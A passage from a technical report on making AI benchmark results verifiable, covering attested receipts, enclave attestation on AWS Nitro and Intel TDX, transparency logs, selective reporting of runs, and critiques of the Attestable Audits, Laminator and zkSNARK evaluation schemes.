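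As with the encryption key described earlier, the program in the enclave generates the key pair itself, so the operator never handles the private key. The program then puts the public key into the attestation document, using a method that depends on the hardware.

On AWS Nitro, the program puts the 32-byte public key into a field called user_data and requests an attestation document. AWS's hypervisor signs the whole document, including this field and the measurements. AWS leaves the field's meaning to a protocol between the enclave software and whoever relies on the document. The reader therefore needs the program's source code to know that these bytes are a receipt-signing key that the program generated itself.

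Intel TDX has a field called REPORTDATA, which holds exactly 64 bytes. Tsyrulnikov wants to bind several things at once, so the program hashes them together with SHA-512, whose output is exactly 64 bytes long:

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ K_connection ‖ K_receipt ‖ nonce ‖ evidence)

K_receipt is the public key for receipts, and K_connection is a separate public key that the enclave uses to set up an encrypted connection. The label marks what the hash is for, the nonce belongs to the session, and the last item is an optional hash of further evidence about the platform. Each variable-length field has its length in front. Without this, "ab" followed by "c" would give the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", and an attacker could try to pass off one set of inputs as another. The checker recomputes the hash from the stated inputs and compares it with the one Intel's hardware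 signed.

After that, the hardware's signature authenticates the measurement and the key together, and the key authenticates each receipt, so one attestation document can support thousands of receipts. The program must use the key only for receipts, because a signature it made for another protocol might be mistaken for one.

Tsyrulnikov describes the attack that key binding is meant to stop. Suppose someone has broken into the program and copied its private key. They obtain a genuine attestation document from another enclave with different measurements, put its hash in a receipt, and sign the receipt with the copied key. A checker who looks only at the signature and the hash finds nothing wrong. With key binding the forgery fails, because the new document doesn't contain the public key that matches the copied private key. But the attacker could keep using the original document, which does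 contain it. Key binding doesn't prevent this, so the scheme still depends on the program keeping the private key secret.

### Checking an attested receipt

RFC 9334 gives the job of judging attestation documents to a Verifier. Tsyrulnikov calls the software that checks receipts a validator, and it either does the Verifier's job as well or relies on someone who does. To conclude that a receipt came from an acceptable enclave, it has to do the following:

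1. Check the receipt's format and signature.
2. Obtain the attestation document whose hash is in the receipt, and follow its certificates up to AWS or Intel.
3. Check that the key that signed the receipt is the one in the document.
4. Compare each measurement in the receipt, byte for byte, with the one in the document.
5. Make sure that no important measurement is missing.
6. Compare the measurements with the reference values for approved software, and reject debug mode and outdated or revoked firmware.
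7. Check that the receipt contains the validator's own nonce, or that its identification number hasn't turned up before.

The fifth check exists because the program that makes the receipt also determines which optional measurements it includes. On TDX, the mandatory measurements describe the platform, while those that identify the application are optional. A validator that compared only the measurements it received could approve a receipt without checking which program issued it.

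Users who want only a signed log can skip the attestation checks. The validator must then report that it verified only the receipt, and nobody may present the result as proof that an enclave was involved.

In July 2026, Cyntrisec's own demonstration software did the full check on Nitro but not on TDX or Google's Confidential Space. On those two platforms, the receipts pointed to an attestation document from start-up, but the attestation of the signing key was in a separate document. The draft does not allow this split, so Tsyrulnikov treats those receipts as signed records without proof of an enclave. The draft's table of test results still shows "PASS" for all three platforms, because "PASS" in that table refers to less than the full check.

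### Three kinds of claim

The signature covers every claim in an AIR receipt, but a reader can't confirm all of them in the same way. Tsyrulnikov sorts them into three classes.

Self-asserted claims are reported by the program without independent evidence. They include the model's name and version, the time, the running time, the peak memory use and a security mode, which can be "production" or "evaluation". "Evaluation" here means a demonstration set-up, not a test of a model, so an enclave running a real safety test would normally be in "production" mode. Validators don't treat "production" as evidence of security, since a program could report it falsely, but validators set up for production must reject "evaluation".

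A claim is externally corroborable if a reader can compare it with something they already have. An auditor who kept the questions and answers can hash them again and compare the results. The model hash also qualifies because a reader can compare it with a published value.

A claim is attestation-corroborable if a reader can check it against the attestation document. The enclave's measurements are an example. The program copies them into the receipt, so they are self-asserted until the validator compares them with the document.

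An evaluation score would be self-asserted, meaning that the program itself reports it. As in the small example at the start of the report, that may be good enough if the measurement shows that the program was built from source code the reader trusts. Tsyrulnikov explicitly assumes that the program fills in the receipt honestly, since the receipt would otherwise be meaningless.

### Why the model hash doesn't prove that the model ran

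A program could copy the model hash in an AIR receipt from a text file without ever opening the model. The receipt's hashes of the request and response wouldn't reveal this, since they identify the two texts without showing that one led to the other.

The missing evidence is in the program's source code, where a reviewer needs to see that the program hashes the model file, loads the same bytes into memory and sends the questions to the loaded model. If the program reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, an operator who controls the storage could swap the file between the two reads. The measurement ties the reviewed source to the program in the enclave.

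A program can report the correct model hash and still compute something other than what the hash suggests. The hash identifies the model's files, but many systems change a model after loading it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Tsyrulnikov states that the hash doesn't establish which computation took place.

AIR defines three ways of computing the model hash: from a single weights file, from several weights files joined in a fixed order, or from a list of files with their individual hashes. Only the list can include the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model works with. Someone could change those without changing a hash of the weights alone. The receipt also has no separate fields for sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding them in a later version,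 but warns that nobody could confirm these self-asserted settings by repeating the inference, because graphics chips don't give exactly the same results each time. For a benchmark, it is better to fix the settings in the measured program.

### Why a start-up attestation doesn't date an inference

An enclave typically requests its attestation document once, when it starts, and may then run for months. Suppose an enclave on Nitro starts on 3 March and issues a receipt dated 1 June. AWS records the time of creation in the attestation document, so AWS vouches for the March date. The June date comes from the enclave's clock, which on Nitro is the clock of the machine outside the enclave. The operator could have set that clock to any date, and the inference may have taken place in September. The attestation document shows only that the key already existed on 3 March.

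A nonce shows freshness only to the person who chose it. Tsyrulnikov therefore says that a receipt alone can't prove its date to a later auditor, and recommends an independent timestamp, such as one from a transparency log.

An evaluation produces one score at the end of a long run, so requesting a fresh attestation document for that score avoids much of the problem. On Nitro, the document gives the reader a date for the result from AWS. The operator of a chatbot that issues a receipt for every answer has a stronger reason to reuse one document across answers.

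### Five cheats

The table compares how well an ordinary signature, an enclave and a log protect against five ways to cheat. It assumes that the hardware is sound and that the program in the enclave loads and hashes the model itself, asks it the questions, grades the answers and signs only the result.

| Cheat | Ordinary signature | Enclave attestation with a suitable measured program | Transparency log |
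|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Other model | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the reader has a reliable hash for the right model | Doesn't stop it |
| Altered scoring | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the grading happens in the enclave | Doesn't stop it |
| False date | Doesn't stop it | Stops an old run from passing as new, if the program waits for a fresh nonce | Stops a new run from passing as old |
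| Withheld runs | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if every run has to be registered before it starts |

The signature fails in every row because the developer is the one cheating and holds the signing key. The signature would stop a third party from changing the score before it reaches the reader.

In a recent example of the second row, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team used different models for different benchmarks. Attested runs would have exposed this, because the reports would have contained different model hashes. Neither kind of receipt would expose a developer who used one specially prepared model for every benchmark and sold another.

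The log fails in the first three rows because it records statements without checking whether they are true. It can still help with the second row by proving that the developer committed to a model's hash before the test.

In the fourth row, the nonce and the log complement each other. The run can't have started before the auditor chose the nonce, and it can't have finished after the log recorded the result:

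t_nonce ≤ t_run ≤ t_log

The auditor knows t_nonce. To let later readers know it too, the auditor can log the nonce on the day it is chosen, which gives them an independent date for each end of the time window.

### What an ordinary signature is good for

Plain signatures are more useful than the table suggests. They take very little computation and run on any computer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) measured a more elaborate receipt, which the software also encrypted and entered in a simulated log. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying it took 0.28. The signed envelope was 467 bytes long. A developer could therefore sign a receipt for each answer in a 500-question test in about a quarter of a second, and the receipts would total about 234 kilobytes. Plain signatures also don't depend on enclave hardware, so a newly discovered way to break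 into a chip doesn't affect them.

A signed receipt is useful mainly because the issuer can't easily disown the statement later. A developer can quietly edit a score on a web page, but if it has signed the score, anyone with a copy can show what it claimed. This makes lying riskier if the lie could be exposed, for example by a former employee or by a regulator who obtains the weights and repeats the test.

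The statement has to be precise enough for someone to refute it. If the developer says only "Our model scored 98 per cent", it can easily explain away a different result. If it signs the hashes of the weights and the questions together with the settings and the score, an inspector who has the files can run the same test and compare. A receipt that gives only a model name, like Chueayen's, would be much weaker evidence.

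It also matters who signs. Figuera argues that a record should come from someone who was present but is independent of the party being recorded. In Figuera's scheme, the service that receives an AI agent's request signs the receipt, not the agent or its operator. When an evaluation runs through an API, the developer and the auditor are both present. The developer can sign each answer so that the auditor can prove what came back, and the auditor can sign the questions and grades so that the developer can prove what the auditor sent. Neither signature shows which weights were behind the API, but proving who sent what would be enough to settle many disputes.

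### Withheld runs

The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with because the developer doesn't have to say anything false. It can run the test ten times, publish the best result and not disclose the other nine. The published run is genuine, so an enclave would attest to it.

Suppose that a test has n = 500 questions and that the model gets each one right with independent probability p = 0.5. Its true score is 50 per cent, and the standard deviation of a single run is

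σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.0224

or about 2.2 percentage points. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten runs averages

50 + 1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 53.4 per cent

The expected best score is 51.3 per cent with two runs, 52.6 with five and 55.6 with a hundred. Statistical tests don't detect this selection of the best score if the reader believes there was only one run. A single run by this model has about a 5 per cent chance of scoring above 53.7 per cent, which many people would accept as good evidence that the model is better than 50 per cent. With ten runs, the chance that at least one scores above 53.7 per cent is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

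Real runs are less independent. Suppose the model always answers 200 of the questions correctly, always gets another 200 wrong, and guesses only on the remaining 100. It still averages 50 per cent, but the standard deviation falls to one point and the best of ten runs averages 51.5. If the model gives the same answers every time, repeating the test doesn't raise the best score.

The developer can then test different versions of the model instead. If N versions are equally good and their scores on the same questions have correlation ρ, the expected best score is μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × m_N, where μ is the true score and m_N is the earlier factor, which was 1.54 for N = 10. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimates such correlations for public models, but the results vary greatly with the method: one estimate is 0.46 and another is 0.92. With the numbers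 above, the expected best score of ten versions would be 52.5 per cent in the first case and 51.0 per cent in the second. An outsider can't infer from estimates for public models how similar a developer's private versions are.

A point or two can matter on a leaderboard. The same analysis examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The gap was large enough to pass a statistical test in only three pairs, even before any correction for hidden selection.

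This kind of selection does happen. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* cites evidence that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete head to head, and released the best. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the winner. In a simulation of versions with an average Arena score of 1200, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points.

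AIR receipts include a sequence number that should go up by one with each receipt, so a gap suggests a receipt is missing. But the count starts again whenever the program restarts, so a developer who doesn't like a result can shut down the enclave and start a new one, whose first receipt is again number one.

### What a transparency log can do about them

A transparency log would at least keep a bad result public once someone has entered it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which puts it on the standards track, unlike the two drafts. Birkholz and colleagues had software suppliers in mind, but the log accepts signed statements on any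 subject.

The issuer sends a signed statement to the log's operator, which the RFC calls a Transparency Service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy and adds the statement to the log. It then returns a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The RFC calls this proof a receipt too, but it comes from the log and doesn't show how a model ran.

Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree. The service hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of eight, the service supplies three neighbouring hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. A log of a million entries needs only 20 hashes. If the operator later changes or deletes an old entry, the root no longer matches the one readers saw before.

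For an evaluation, the log independently establishes the latest date the result could have been produced, and it prevents the developer from quietly withdrawing the result. If someone steals a signing key, Figuera proposes using the log's timestamp to decide whether a receipt came before or after the key was revoked, because a thief can backdate a receipt but not its log entry.

Birkholz and colleagues say in the RFC that issuers may register some statements in the log and hold back others, and they advise readers to reject any statement that isn't in a log they trust. If readers follow this advice, the developer has to log the result it wants to publish, but not the other nine results. Readers also can't assume that the entries appear in the order the issuer signed them, unless the log's policy guarantees it.

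Tsyrulnikov reaches the same conclusion about AIR receipts and suggests additional rules, such as compulsory submission or a counter that only goes up. For an evaluation, the most useful rule would probably be to register each run before anyone knows its result. The auditor could build this into the test program:

1. The program generates a random number for the run and signs an entry with that number, the model hash and the question hash.
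2. It waits for the log's proof that the entry is there, and checks it with a public key stored in the program.
3. Only then does it start the test. At the end it signs the score together with the same number.

The developer can still suppress a bad score, but everyone can see that a run started and no result followed. Since the run may also have crashed, the auditor needs a rule, agreed in advance, for handling missing results. Otherwise the developer can blame any missing score on a crash.

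Readers also have to find all the entries. Figuera points out that a proof of inclusion shows that a given receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt matching a search. An operator could return ten valid entries and omit another ten. A reader can avoid this by downloading the entire log, or by requiring issuers to use several independent logs and searching them all. Even a complete search for one model hash would not reveal that a developer had selected among several versions, because each version has its own hash and would appear to have been tested once, so readers should search by developer and by test.

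If the questions are secret, the auditor can count runs without a log. Each new enclave has a new key, so the auditor has to encrypt the questions for it again, and can write the program to run them only once. With a public test, the developer can try 27 versions on its own machines, where no receipt is required, and then put only the best one through an attested run. If that version scored highest through sampling luck, the attested run will on average bring it back to its true score. But if the settings make the model answer almost the same way each time, a version that happened to suit those particular questions will do just as well again, and the log will correctly show one run and one score. An auditor who wants to rely on the log should therefore use new or secret questions rather than a public exam such as MMLU.

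## Attestable Audits: safety benchmarks run in an AWS enclave

*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, is designed for whole evaluation runs, whereas receipts like AIR record single requests and transparency logs accept signed statements about anything. The scheme has three protocols: a preparation protocol makes a smaller copy of a model, an audit protocol tests it, and an inference protocol lets users question a model and get its test result with each answer.

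### Goals and adversaries

The scheme assumes that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor shares its code and questions only with a regulator, and that everything runs on rented machines that neither of them trusts. It has six goals:

- Model verifiability: the attestation contains hashes of the model's weights and code.
- Audit verifiability: each result is tied to an approved version of the test.
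- Confidentiality: the weights and the test data stay secret.
- Transparency: the hashes of the enclave's base image, the model and the test are public, and outsiders can verify how the image was built.
- Statelessness: nothing from one user's session is left over for the next.
- Output verifiability: a user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. A network attacker can intercept, alter or forge messages. A physical or privileged attacker, such as the machine's operator, can copy the memory, reset the virtual machine to an earlier state, or use side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing. Isolation and memory encryption defend against this second attacker.

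The scheme doesn't try to prevent denial of service, so an operator can refuse to run a test or withhold its result. The published protocols also don't protect against replayed messages, though Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need to.

### Preparing a smaller copy of the model

Quantizing a model means storing its weights with fewer bits. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, so it takes up roughly 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy fits more easily into an enclave, but outsiders would normally have to take the developer's word that it comes from the original. In the preparation protocol, an enclave does the conversion:

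1. The enclave starts from a public image, generates a key pair (pk, sk), and publishes an attestation document containing pk.
2. The developer checks the document and creates a symmetric key k, together with a sealed version c that only the holder of sk can open.
3. The developer encrypts the model M with k and sends it in along with c.
4. The enclave recovers k, decrypts M and computes the quantized copy M_q.
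5. It hashes both files and asks the hardware to attest to the two hashes, h_M and h_Mq.
6. It returns M_q encrypted, publishes the attestation in a transparency log and shuts down.

The conversion program is part of the image, so the measurement identifies it. A reader can then accept a file with hash h_Mq as a quantized copy of the file with hash h_M, without seeing either file.

Schnabl and colleagues say the developer can deploy M and present the audit of M_q as a valid approximation. But the attestation only proves where M_q came from. Rounding billions of weights changes some of a model's answers, and only testing can show which ones.

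The researchers compared copies of the model at different precisions outside the enclave. Of the MMLU answers their code could parse, 56.2 per cent were correct for the 4-bit copy and 57.5 per cent for the 8-bit copy. On a summarising task, the 4-bit copy scored 0.488 for similarity to reference summaries, the 8-bit copy 0.49 and a 2-bit copy 0.443. On 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the 2-bit copy gave 10 toxic answers, the 4-bit copy 12 and the 8-bit copy 11.

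These averages are encouraging, but the comparison didn't include the 16-bit original. The toxicity counts are also too small to show that the copies are equally safe. Twelve toxic answers in 500 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4 to 4.1 per cent, so one copy could be twice as toxic as another. Distinguishing a rate of 2.4 per cent from one of 2.2 would take roughly 43,000 prompts per copy. Even if the rates were equal, the two copies might fail on different prompts.

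Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the preparation step could also include fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). An attested derivation would then be even weaker evidence about behaviour, because fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour. A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the copy that was tested.

### Running the audit

The audit protocol uses a new enclave, and both sides send it their secrets:

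1. The enclave generates a key pair and attests to the public key, as before.
2. The developer sends in M_q, encrypted. The auditor sends in the audit code AC and the audit dataset AD, encrypted with a different key.
3. The enclave creates a sandbox and runs AC on the model and the dataset. AC outputs a single aggregated result, R.
4. The enclave computes h_Mq, the hash of the model, and h_AC+AD, a joint hash of the code and the dataset, and requests an attestation.
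5. It publishes R and the attestation, then shuts down.

In the first section's example, the enclave's image included the test program, so the measurement identified the test. In *Attestable Audits*, the measurement covers only the general software that receives the files, runs the test and computes the hashes. AWS's documented measurements describe the image and the rented machine, not files that arrive later, so the test has to be identified by its hash.

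This lets one public image serve many audits and lets the auditor keep the code secret. It also saves memory. A Nitro enclave has no disk and holds its file system in memory, so it can need memory several times the size of its image. Schnabl and colleagues therefore sent large files in after start-up.

If the code is public but the questions are secret, an outsider can't recompute the joint hash h_AC+AD and so can't confirm that the enclave ran the public code. Separate hashes for the code and the questions would solve this.

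The sandbox stops the auditor's code or the model from tampering with the hashes, much as it does in attestable builds. Limiting the output to a single result also protects the developer, who may not be allowed to read AC to check whether it tries to copy out the weights. If the enclave accepts only a whole number from 0 to 500 as the result, each run can leak at most about 9 bits.

The hashes should also cover the grader, because a more lenient grader would give the same answers a better score. In the evaluation described in *Haven*, the project's code repository, published under the name chrisschnabl, the enclave loads a BERT model, a small language model used in grading, after Llama and before the dataset. The printed algorithm doesn't include a separate grader, so the grader presumably counts as part of AC.

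### Why the result itself has to be signed

Schnabl and colleagues say that the final attestation binds the model and the test to the result R. But in line 17 of their Algorithm 2, as printed, the enclave requests only

ATTEST({h_Mq, h_AC+AD})

and it publishes R separately two lines later. A document produced this way would prove that the approved software ran this test on this model, but not what the result was.

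Suppose the enclave finds that the model gave toxic answers to 2.4 per cent of the prompts. The enclave has no internet connection of its own, and according to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, it can communicate only with the rented machine that launched it, so the figure has to pass through that machine. If the developer controls the machine, it can change 2.4 to 0.4 and publish the false figure with the genuine attestation document. A reader who checks the signature, the measurements and both hashes will find nothing wrong. A transparency log doesn't help, because it would contain the false figure too.

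The remedy is to include R:

ATTEST({h_Mq, h_AC+AD, R})

Any change to R would then invalidate the hardware's signature. Two SHA-256 hashes take up only 64 bytes, and the signed data field can hold up to 1,024, according to Anjuna, which makes software for running programs in Nitro enclaves. Anjuna suggests using the field for such things as "operation results".

Line 17 is probably a slip, because the preparation algorithm attests to both its input and its output, the inference algorithm includes R, and the paper's notation calls for a hash of the output. The printed algorithms contain other apparent slips. In line 11 of the audit algorithm, the enclave opens the developer's sealed key when it needs the auditor's. Line 14 of the preparation algorithm encrypts the quantized model with c instead of k, but c is sent openly, so anyone who copied it could decrypt the model. The description in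 *Haven* doesn't make clear which data the prototype signs, so anyone building on the design would need to check the code.

### Serving users the audited model

The inference protocol is meant to show users that the model answering them is the one that was audited:

1. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own start-up attestation, together with a new public key.
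2. The developer sends in the model, encrypted. The enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the attestations.
3. The user checks the start-up attestation and sends an encrypted prompt, p.
4. The enclave runs the model in a sandbox and gets an answer, x.
5. It requests an attestation of HASH(M), p, x and R, and sends this to the user with the answer, encrypted.

The user now has evidence that this answer came from a model with this hash. If the answer is dangerous, they can show the document to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also imagine the operator of a self-driving car using such records in court after an accident, to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The scheme would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

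The protocol depends on R being authentic. If the audit enclave didn't sign R, the inference enclave has to get it from an untrusted source. The inference enclave then includes R in its own attestation, which puts a genuine hardware signature on a number the operator could have made up.

Users can also be misled if the developer serves the original M after an audit of M_q. The final document contains the hash of M and the score R, although R is the score of M_q. Users can notice this only by checking the attestation from the preparation step.

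R also applies only to the settings used in the run. In the ToxicChat runs, the model had a temperature of 0.3, a limit of 256 new tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and a plain instruction to be helpful. A commercial service might use a different temperature or add hidden instructions to every prompt without changing the hash of the weights. The measured image would have to fix these settings as well.

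The guarantee covers only people whose answers come from such an enclave. A developer could run one for customers who ask for it and serve everyone else from ordinary machines. Those customers would have only the developer's word that they were getting the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues report measurements only for audit runs, so it is unclear how well the inference protocol would work with many users. The protocol as printed shuts down the enclave after a single answer, although the text describes a fresh enclave for each session. Copying a model into the enclave took up to two minutes. At the prototype's average speed, it would take about another 20 seconds to generate a 38-token answer, the median length in the summarising task. The researchers also acknowledge that users might be able to extract the model through their prompts, and leave this problem open.

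### The experiment

For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used a 4-bit quantized version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ToxicChat and XSum, in which the model writes short summaries of documents. For ToxicChat, a small classifier labeled each answer as toxic or non-toxic.

Only ToxicChat tests for harmful behaviour, and just 1.78 per cent of its prompts are attempts to get around the model's safety training. The researchers chose the three benchmarks to represent different ways of scoring answers, but didn't include one that uses a second large model as the judge.

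Attestable Audits compared the enclave with three set-ups that had no enclave. One had the same number of processor cores as the enclave, one cost the same per hour, and one used a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models.

| | Enclave | Same cores | Same price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | m5.2xlarge | m5.xlarge | m5.2xlarge | NVIDIA L40S |
| Cores used | 4 | 4 | 8 | – |
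| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU, correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

An enclave shouldn't change a model's answers, so the three set-ups without a GPU ought to get similar scores. Their widest gap on MMLU is 4.0 points, between 52.6 and 48.6 per cent. If the runs are independent samples of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is

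√(0.526 × 0.474/500 + 0.486 × 0.514/500) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, well within what chance would produce. The same is true of the toxicity rates, where the widest gap is 0.7 points and the standard error about 0.9. Schnabl and colleagues give only averages for the summaries in these set-ups, so those differences can't be tested in the same way.

If all the set-ups received the same questions, comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test. Let b and c be the numbers of questions that only one of the two runs answered correctly. The test statistic is then

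z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

A gap of 4.0 points means b − c = 20, which would be statistically significant if b + c were below about 104. A total that low is quite possible for two runs of the same model, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate it.

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to random sampling of the model's words, but they also fixed the random seed at 1337 to make the results reproducible. The same model with the same seed should give much the same answers, so something else may have varied, such as the rounding of calculations spread over different numbers of cores. An auditor who wants to confirm a score by repeating the run would need to know the cause.

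The number of graded answers may also have varied slightly, since neither 1.7 nor 58.9 per cent is a possible score out of exactly 500. The researchers skipped prompts that were too long for the model's context window, which may explain the variation.

The GPU scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave on MMLU, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the GPU's higher precision and a difference in context size. Much of it may come from answers in the wrong format, since the enclave's score rises to 57.4 per cent when unparsable answers are excluded. Still, an auditor who reported 51.4 per cent for the quantized copy would give a misleading picture of the original.

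### What the enclave costs

The price per 100,000 tokens follows from the hourly price and the speed:

price = 100,000 × hourly price/(3,600 × tokens per second)

Holori's *AWS m5.2xlarge Price* lists the enclave's machine at $0.384 an hour. At that price and 1.84 tokens per second, the formula gives $5.80, which matches the table.

Schnabl and colleagues state in their introduction that the benchmarks run at 2.2 times the cost of inference on ordinary processors (CPUs) and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. A reader would take both figures to describe the enclave, but only the 2.2 does:

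- Enclave against the same number of cores: 5.80/2.61 ≈ 2.2
- Same cores without an enclave against the GPU: 2.61/0.12 ≈ 21.7
- Enclave against the GPU: 5.80/0.12 ≈ 48

The body of the paper correctly gives 21.7 as the extra cost of using CPUs, but the conclusion again applies that figure to the prototype, which cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Security accounts for very little of this difference. With the same number of cores, the enclave run was only 10 per cent slower than a CPU run outside it. The enclave's machine cost twice as much because it had eight cores, of which the enclave used four. The remaining factor of 21.7 comes from running the model without a GPU. The comparison also understates the GPU's advantage, because the GPU ran the 16-bit model, which involves more data.

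For a small test, a 48-fold increase in cost is still affordable. A run of 500 questions averaging 200 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total, would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with 8 minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. An auditor could accept that for an occasional run, but not for a test with tens of thousands of prompts or very long answers. Schnabl and colleagues therefore recommend their prototype for smaller, hand-crafted datasets.

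"Attestable Audits" predicts that larger rented machines would reduce the overhead by a factor of two to five. It estimates that a production version on GPUs that support enclaves would probably have an overhead "as small as 5×", but it doesn't test the protocol on such a GPU or say exactly what the baseline is. If the baseline is the unprotected GPU in the paper's experiment, the price would be about 60 cents per 100,000 tokens. The paper also argues that developers can bear the cost more easily than regulators, who often have little money.

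### Relying on AWS

The developer and the auditor trust AWS to keep their secrets, as well as not to fake a result. Schnabl and colleagues say that full-memory encryption protects the data from physical attackers, but the m5 machines they rented probably didn't have it. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the machine types with encrypted memory, and m5 isn't among them. The Intel machines on that list have Ice Lake or newer processors. AWS's *Amazon EC2 M5 Instances* lists the m5 processors as Skylake or Cascade Lake, which are older.

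Someone with physical access to the memory chips might therefore have been able to read the model weights and the benchmark questions. This did no harm in the experiment because both were public, but an audit with real secrets should use a newer machine type.

Memory encryption wouldn't remove the need to trust AWS's hypervisor. Developers also need to take care with the enclave's own software. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) warns that bugs could compromise even these hardened environments and gives advice on randomness, side channels and timekeeping.

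To reduce this reliance on AWS, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating every step on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also puts the weights and the questions into several kinds of enclave, and a break in any one of them would leak both. A developer worried mainly about theft may well prefer to trust AWS alone.

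## Laminator and zkSNARKs: two ways to prove an accuracy figure

The year before Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, two groups published systems that prove a model's test score while keeping its weights secret. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, ran the test inside an Intel SGX enclave and had the hardware sign the score. In South, Camuto and colleagues' system (2024), described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, the model's owner computes a mathematical proof that the model gave each answer, which requires no special hardware. Both groups worked with very small models, but their systems were early examples of approaches that have since been applied to large language models.

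### Property cards

A model card is a short document where a developer describes a model's purpose, training and test scores. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Google and Hugging Face use both, but readers have to trust whoever fills them in. Duddu and colleagues add the inference card, which records that a particular answer came from a particular model and input. They call all three types "property cards", and Laminator is their system for making the entries checkable.

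Hugging Face already offers to measure some metrics itself and sign the card. But the developer has to hand over the model, and Hugging Face can't tell from the model how the developer trained it. Laminator does the measuring in an enclave instead and defines these attestations, where h is a hash function:

- Distribution: the enclave measures a property of the training data, such as the proportion of women, and signs it together with h(D_train).
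- Training: the enclave trains the model M itself and signs a statement that ties h(M) to the training data, the architecture and the settings.
- Accuracy: the enclave tests the model and signs h(M), h(D_test) and the score.
- Fairness: the same, with a measure such as the difference between how often the model rejects men and women.
- Robustness: the enclave first alters the test data slightly in ways meant to mislead the model, signs the hash of the altered data, and then measures accuracy on it.
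- Inference: the enclave signs h(M) with the hashes of one input and one output.

The accuracy score is

A = (1/N) Σ 1[M(x_i) = y_i]

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The signature covers A itself, which the printed audit algorithm in *Attestable Audits* leaves out.

The hashes link the attestations to one another. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the inference card for that decision contains h(M). An accuracy attestation with the same h(M) shows how the model scored. A training attestation with h(M) links the model to h(D_train), and a distribution attestation with h(D_train) shows the makeup of the training data. Outside certifiers can sign statements about the datasets, for example that h(D_test) is the hash of a standard test. Duddu and colleagues call the full set of attestations and certificates an assertion bundle.

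The training attestation makes the accuracy figure more meaningful, because a developer can train a model on the answers to a public test and still obtain a genuine accuracy attestation. According to Duddu and colleagues, Laminator can attest to anything that Python code can measure, so a developer could add an attestation that the training and test data share no records.

### The SGX prototype

Laminator runs on Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run inside SGX. A Python script called the measurer runs the evaluation, and Gramine includes the script and its libraries in the enclave's measurement. The script hashes each input file while reading it into memory, so the operator can't swap the file between hashing and use.

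The verifier has a list of approved enclaves and the claims each may attest to, so it won't accept a claim about a model's accuracy from an enclave approved only to describe datasets. The prototype has this list built in, but Duddu and colleagues suggest that an endorser could sign these permissions instead.

They tried it on three tasks: predicting income from census records, age from photographs of faces, and whether a film review is positive. The models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters. The table shows three of the six accuracy tests.

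| Test | Parameters | Time without attestation | Time added by Laminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, small model | 12,290 | 9.72 s | 0.03 s |
| Faces, large model | 14.7 million | 22.3 min | 1.27 s |
| Film reviews, large model | 1.97 million | 108.6 min | 0.14 s |

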